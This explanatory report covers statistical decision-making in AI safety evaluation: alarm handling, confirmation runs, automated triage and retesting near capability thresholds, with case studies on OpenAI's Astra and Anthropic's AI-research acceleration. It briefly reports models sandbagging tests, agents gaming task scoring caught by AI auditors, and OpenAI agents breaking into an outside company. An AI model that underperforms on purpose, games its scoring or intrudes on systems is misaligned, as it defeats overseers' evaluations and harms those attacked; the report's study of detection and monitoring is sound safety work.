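Grouping alarms into one daily message works much less well when the false alarms are independent. With 50 measures, each with a 5% daily chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off on 92% of days, so engineers would still get a message about 337 days a year. The company could instead test the average of all 50 measures, but a four-point fall in refusals on one topic would move that average by only 0.08 points. If the topic were biological weapons, having fewer false alarms would not justify that loss of sensitivity. Grouping can also hide a second fault that starts while engineers are still working on the first, unless each newly affected measure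 triggers a new message.

Severity levels keep the most disruptive alarms for the most serious problems. The company might page an engineer when the model refuses fewer of the most dangerous requests, and put all other changes in a weekly list. Changes on the list would then wait three or four days on average before anyone saw them.

The hospital in Drew and colleagues' study already ranked alarms by four severity levels, the lowest of which was silent. About 85% of alarms were silent, but the audible ones still came to 187 per bed per day. The hospital's ranking was part of the problem. It had raised the alarm for one harmless rhythm from the manufacturer's default, a silent message, to an audible warning. That warning sounded 4,361 times during the month studied, and 95% of those alarms were false.

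Giving an alarm a low rank can also be dangerous. A noisy heart signal first produces only a silent message, but if the noise continues, the monitor stops detecting abnormal rhythms. Ranking the company's grader errors low could cause a similar problem, because a failing grader might hide a fall in refusals. The risk is smaller if any alarm left unresolved for a set time moves up in rank, but the problem continues until then.

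### Confirmation runs

The company can also repeat a test after an alarm and call an engineer only if the second run raises an alarm too. If the runs are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.25%. The second run will miss some real changes, but making it larger reduces the number missed. The table shows the effect for the team with 50 daily measures, assuming an accurate baseline.

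| Rule | False alarms a year | Power | Average testing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, 5% false-alarm rate | 913 | 80% | 1.00 |
| One run, 0.25% false-alarm rate | 46 | 41% | 1.00 |
| Second run of the same size | 46 | 64% | 1.05 |
| Second run twice as large | 46 | 78% | 1.10 |

A confirmation run is a much better use of responses than a stricter limit, because it is needed only after an alarm. The larger second run eliminates 95% of the team's false alarms with about 10% more testing and hardly any loss of power.

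A second run of the same size is less attractive to a company that tests one measure every 38 days. With the costs used earlier, the company has a false alarm about once in two years, so a second run would save only about $9,000 a year in investigations. It would also lower the test's power, which would add about 12 days to the average delay in detecting a change and cost about $24,000 a year.

The two comparisons also have to be independent, and using the same April score for both makes them less so. When all three runs are the same size and use fresh prompts, the rerun will confirm nearly one false alarm in five instead of one in 20. It is also usually better to do the rerun on another day, when server conditions are likely to differ.

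Waiting is also risky, because a real fault may end before the second run. Drew and colleagues' study of monitor alarms gives some idea of the trade-off. In one unit, 91% of the alarms for a change in part of the heart signal ended within a minute. Doctors look for changes that last at least a minute when they diagnose a temporary shortage of blood to the heart, so a one-minute delay would remove most of these alarms with little harm. A 30-second delay for ventricular tachycardia alarms would have kept the alarms for all 12 episodes that needed treatment, but staff would have learned of each one 30 seconds later.

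The company can reasonably wait a day if refusals of ordinary harmful requests have fallen by four points. If its filter against biological weapons seems to have stopped working, it should call an engineer at once and do the second run in the meantime.

### Automated triage

Automated triage uses software to investigate alarms and pass on only those that seem real. For example, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before any human response. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026) describes filters where combining small detectors with a larger classifier greatly reduced cost and lowered the error rate.

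However, every stage can discard a real problem, as in two-stage testing. If a test detects 80% of changes and each of three triage stages passes on 95% of those it receives, 69% of all changes would reach an engineer.

The software can also send people too many false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a brief news summary, reports a study in which AI models checked the records of other AI agents. According to the summary, the auditors caught about 98% of the cases in which an agent had gamed the scoring of its task, but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so about 40% of the alarms were true. If misbehaviour were ten times rarer and the auditors equally accurate, only about 6% would be true.

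Engineers don't see the alarms that the software dismisses, so wrong dismissals can go unnoticed for a long time. The company should have someone check a random sample of them. If a sample of 300 includes no real change, the 3/*n* rule puts the share of real ones below about 1%, which would still allow up to nine among 900 dismissed alarms. The company can also test the software on alarms from known faults, much as OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

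Exceptions that suppress known false alarms need checking too. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that such exceptions build up and persist in rule sets for detecting cyberattacks. An engineer might sensibly mute alarms about one topic while a supplier repairs its servers, and then forget to turn them back on. Giving every exception an expiry date would bring back some false alarms but limit how long a forgotten exception could hide a real change.

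## When a result near a capability threshold calls for a retest

A developer with a new model has to decide whether it can do anything dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. The developer compares a score with a fixed limit, so a constant bias from a lenient grader or weak elicitation doesn't cancel out the way it does when the company compares two months' scores to see whether its chatbot has changed.

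The developer also makes this decision about once per model, whereas a weekly monitor that misses a change can catch it a week later. Wrongly clearing a dangerous model is usually much worse than wrongly flagging a safe one, because it may give attackers a tool for breaking into hospitals or banks, while a false alarm delays the release and leaves honest users annoyed by the filters. Even with a miss rate of 5% per model, a developer that assesses ten dangerous models has about a 40% chance of clearing at least one, if the errors are independent.

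Many capability thresholds are defined in words. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the Critical level in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. No test measures this directly, so the developer chooses tests that seem to track it and sets a warning score for each. Even with a precise test score, the developer can still be unsure whether the model has reached the threshold.

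### Nine successes in 20 attempts

Suppose a developer gives a new model 20 hacking tasks of similar difficulty and has set the warning line at a 50% success rate. The model succeeds at nine, or 45%. The standard error is 11 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 67%.

Suppose the threshold is 10 successes in 20 attempts and a model scores nine. A model with a true success rate of 50% would score nine or fewer 41% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would do so about one time in eight. A model with a true rate of only 40% would reach the threshold about one time in four. A score of nine is therefore compatible with a true rate well below the threshold or well above it.

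The developer could retest. If the success rate stayed at 45%, the top of the interval would drop below 50% only after about 380 attempts in total. At 48% it would take about 2,400, and for a model with a true success rate of exactly 50%, no number of attempts would be enough. Software tasks cost about $4 per attempt by the earlier estimate, so 380 attempts would cost about $1,500, which is easily worth paying. If each attempt takes a day of an expert's time, 380 attempts would take about a year and a half of work. That much precision may not be worth having, because nobody knows that the danger begins at exactly 50%.

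Another option is to act at a score below the threshold, which leaves a margin for noise. The developer could set that score so that a model with a true rate of 50% falls below it no more than about 5% of the time.

| Attempts | Lower line | Chance of missing a model at 50% | Chance of flagging a model at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 successes (30%) | 2% | 87% |
| 100 | 42 successes (42%) | 4% | 38% |
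| 400 | 184 successes (46%) | 5% | 1% |

Nine successes in 20 attempts are well above the lower line of six, so this developer would treat its model as dangerous. Extra attempts hardly change the protection against misses, but they greatly reduce how many weaker models the developer flags. This margin covers only noise, while the margins that Anthropic and Google have used allow for progress before the next test, so a developer needs a margin large enough for both.

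The developer could also assume that the model has crossed the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards while it learns more. If every success rate was equally likely before the test, nine successes in 20 leave about a one-in-three chance that the true rate is 50% or higher. Treating the model as dangerous is then the better choice on average if a miss would be more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. For a serious hacking ability, a miss is probably far worse than that.

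Finally, the developer could seek another kind of evidence, for instance by having security experts try the model on real, well-defended software. More attempts at the same 20 tasks can't show whether those tasks resemble the real threat. A single success against a real target can show that the ability exists, but a failure is much weaker evidence because the experts may not have found the best way to use the model.

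The developer can apply safeguards immediately and then spend its testing budget on the larger source of uncertainty. More attempts make sense if the tasks closely match the danger being assessed, and a different kind of evidence makes more sense if they don't.

None of the statistics above account for sandbagging, which is a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. For this, OpenAI requires either elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging or a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without it. The 67% at the top of the developer's interval is not such a bound, because it holds only if the model was not sandbagging.

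### Retesting only after unwelcome results

A developer that wants to release its model may accept any score below the threshold but repeat the test after any score at or above it, in case the high score was a fluke. Each repeat gives the model another chance to pass, even though it looks like extra care. The table shows how often a model would be cleared for release under this practice if each test has 20 attempts and the threshold is ten successes.

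| True success rate | One test | Up to two tests | Up to three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 76% | 94% | 99% |
| 50% | 41% | 65% | 80% |
| 60% | 13% | 24% | 34% |

Pooling the results reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose the developer retests only after a high score and then judges all 40 attempts together. A model with a true rate of 50% passes 55% of the time, compared with 44% if the developer always made 40 attempts. The difference arises because the developer never retests after a low first score.

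A rule fixed in advance prevents this. It should set the number of attempts, how to combine them, what counts as a faulty run and what happens if the result is still unclear. For example, the developer could decide that five or fewer successes in 20 attempts put the model below the line and 15 or more put it above. After any other score, the developer makes 80 more attempts and places the model below the line if it has fewer than 42 successes in all 100. This rule would miss a model with a true success rate of 50% at most 6.5% of the time, whatever result the developer was hoping for. A sequential test against a fixed limit gives similar protection with more freedom about when to stop.

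A developer should also plan, before anyone sees a result, to check for both contamination (leaked test material) and poor elicitation. Contamination tends to raise scores and poor elicitation lowers them, so a developer that investigates only its high scores will correct those that are too high and miss those that are too low.

### How OpenAI decided about Astra

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in August 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it meets either of two qualitative conditions. The first is finding and exploiting zero-day flaws (those the software's maker doesn't yet know about) of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. The second is planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

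On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability. It based this on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level, one step below.

The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. While it was unclear whether Astra had reached that level, OpenAI paused internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security rules, but not all work on Astra. It also isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that some training and evaluation of Astra met the new rules but that a significant number of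 tasks were still on hold. It had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI then gathered more evidence, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence behind the decision. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. To reduce the chance that Astra had seen the flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it used two previously unknown flaws.

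Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both. In the browser, its attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

Repeating ExploitBench would have done little to settle this case, because another perfect score would not have ruled out contamination. The new version had only 20 flaws, so a score near the middle would have had a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, as in the example of nine successes in 20. But noise hardly affects the evidence from finding a real zero-day flaw, because one success shows that the model can do it.

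The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while the published expert tests cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI still had to judge whether success on these two targets implied success on many others. That inference seems reasonable, since browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software, but more attempts at the same two targets would not have proved it.

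### Anthropic, METR and a factor of two

Anthropic's judgement was much closer on automated AI research, where the concern is that models will speed up the development of their successors faster than people can check them. According to the summary in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects its models' abilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI rather than, say, more computing power.

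In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" and judged that it had not met the threshold. The company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

METR, a non-profit organisation in California that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the report along with other unpublished data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private and public versions differed. The private one gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

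METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are consistent because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

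On the same day, METR published a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models by October. Part of the assessment used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which compare the rate of progress since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

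| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Noise accounts for part of the uncertainty, since the interval around 1.9 includes 2. But Brinsa points out that this interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. If Anthropic ran every benchmark a thousand times, the interval would shrink, but alternative analyses would still give results both above and below 2. METR found that most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well.

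The choice of evidence matters more. When METR used models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. Including unreleased models raises the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares the new figure of about 1.9 with an earlier one of about 1.7 that lacked the most recent internal models. The baseline also matters, because if Anthropic's fastest sustained rate before AI helped was 10% higher than the rate behind METR's 1.97, that figure would drop to about 1.8.

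The disagreement about the August report seems to have been mostly about wording. Anthropic privately estimated the factor at just below two, and METR calculated 1.97. Anthropic publicly reported less than two, whereas METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The threshold has no stated confidence level, so whether it was crossed in August depends on how sure Anthropic has to be. It was not crossed if the company must show that the factor is above two, but by Anthropic's private account it probably was if a reasonable chance is enough.

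By early November, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the published evidence shows that the company has already crossed it. Outsiders can't check this properly because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

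More exact wording would help, but it can delay detection. One measure of self-improvement in OpenAI's framework is developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator because the acceleration must last for months before it can be confirmed. The framework pairs it with an earlier sign, a research agent better than any human scientist, but identifying one again requires judgement.

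A developer can also change the wording of the threshold. This can be justified, for instance if the old wording turned out to track the danger poorly. But changing it after seeing a result creates the same bias as retesting until the result is welcome. The developer could avoid this bias by applying the old wording to every model it has already tested and the new wording only to later ones.

### What more runs can settle

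A test is saturated when models solve nearly all of it. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes the company's lower confidence about automated research to the saturation of its best task-based tests. Saturation particularly affects tests that developers use to rule out danger. A developer has some reason to think that a model lacks the ability if it fails such a test, but learns only that the model may be dangerous if it passes.

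When a model solves every task in a test, more runs can't show whether it could solve a harder task, such as running a research project for a month. If it solves all 20 tasks in a test, its true success rate on similar tasks is above 86% with 95% confidence. A thousand successes in a row would raise that lower bound to 99.7%, but only for similar tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

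When a result is near a capability threshold, developers tend to rely on people's opinions. For its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used mainly a survey of 16 staff to make its decision about automated research, and it judged the risk to be very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

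A survey of 16 people has a wide margin of error. Even if all 16 had agreed that the model could not automate their work, as many as 17% of similar staff might have disagreed. Asking 160 people would reduce that figure to about 2%, but only if they formed their opinions independently. Colleagues share tools, meetings and rumours, so their errors are probably correlated, like errors in responses collected on one busy server.

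A larger survey also doesn't help if the question is about the wrong quantity. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the company's most capable internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. More responses would make the average more precise, but the threshold concerns how fast the whole company progresses, which also depends on computing power and how long experiments take.

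Connecting the two requires a model of how research works. Cotra assumes that computing keeps growing at its usual rate, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If people's work and computing for experiments contribute equally to those improvements, people's work has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten. This is surprisingly close to the 12 in the polls, but a different assumption about the role of computing would give a different answer from the same votes.

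Outside evaluators rely on judgement too. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten working days of access. Rerunning the benchmarks would make the scores more precise, but METR would still have to judge what they imply about research.

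A developer can roughly replicate a judgement by giving the same evidence to two groups of experts who don't talk to each other and seeing how often they reach different decisions. If they often disagree, a single group's verdict is not reliable enough to clear a model near the threshold. Even if they agree, both groups could still be wrong, particularly if they see only evidence that the developer has selected.

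### Acting before the evidence is clear

Precautionary classification means treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the evidence leaves serious doubt. The main argument for it is that failing to recognise a crossing can do lasting damage, while a developer can relax safeguards later. It also gives the developer a reason to find better evidence quickly, because an unclear result leads to stronger safeguards. If the developer could carry on as before after an unclear result, it would have a reason to argue and delay, since better evidence might add restrictions but would not remove any.

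Astra is a good example of the benefit of tightening controls early. OpenAI did so on 7 August, 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion. If it had waited, a model with Critical hacking ability would have spent those weeks under looser controls, shortly after other OpenAI agents had broken into an outside company.

Precaution also has drawbacks. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". At launch, it restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also stop work unrelated to cybersecurity. Precaution can even create some danger, because flaws stay open for longer if people who defend networks can't use a model to find them.

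"Cannot rule out" is also too weak a standard unless the developer says how much doubt it will accept. A model that fails all 20 hacking tasks could still have a true success rate of up to 14%. If the warning line were 10%, no model could pass a test of that size, and the developer would apply the same safeguards to a weak model as to Astra. Staff might then take the classification less seriously because every model would receive it.

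Safeguards can still fail after a developer classifies a model as dangerous. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its filters and changed its past assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. In OpenAI's tests of hacking requests that used jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but other safeguards would still need to catch the remaining 8.5%.

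Precaution is therefore easiest to justify when a result is near the threshold, a miss would have severe consequences and the extra safeguards are temporary. The developer should decide at the start what evidence would justify lifting the safeguards, because otherwise it will either keep them indefinitely or drop them when they become inconvenient. After nine successes in 20 attempts, for example, it could restrict access at once and make the 80 further attempts its rule requires. It could then lift the restrictions if the total number of successes stays below 42 and experts, given a month and the best available tools, fail to get the model to break into a real, well-defended system.
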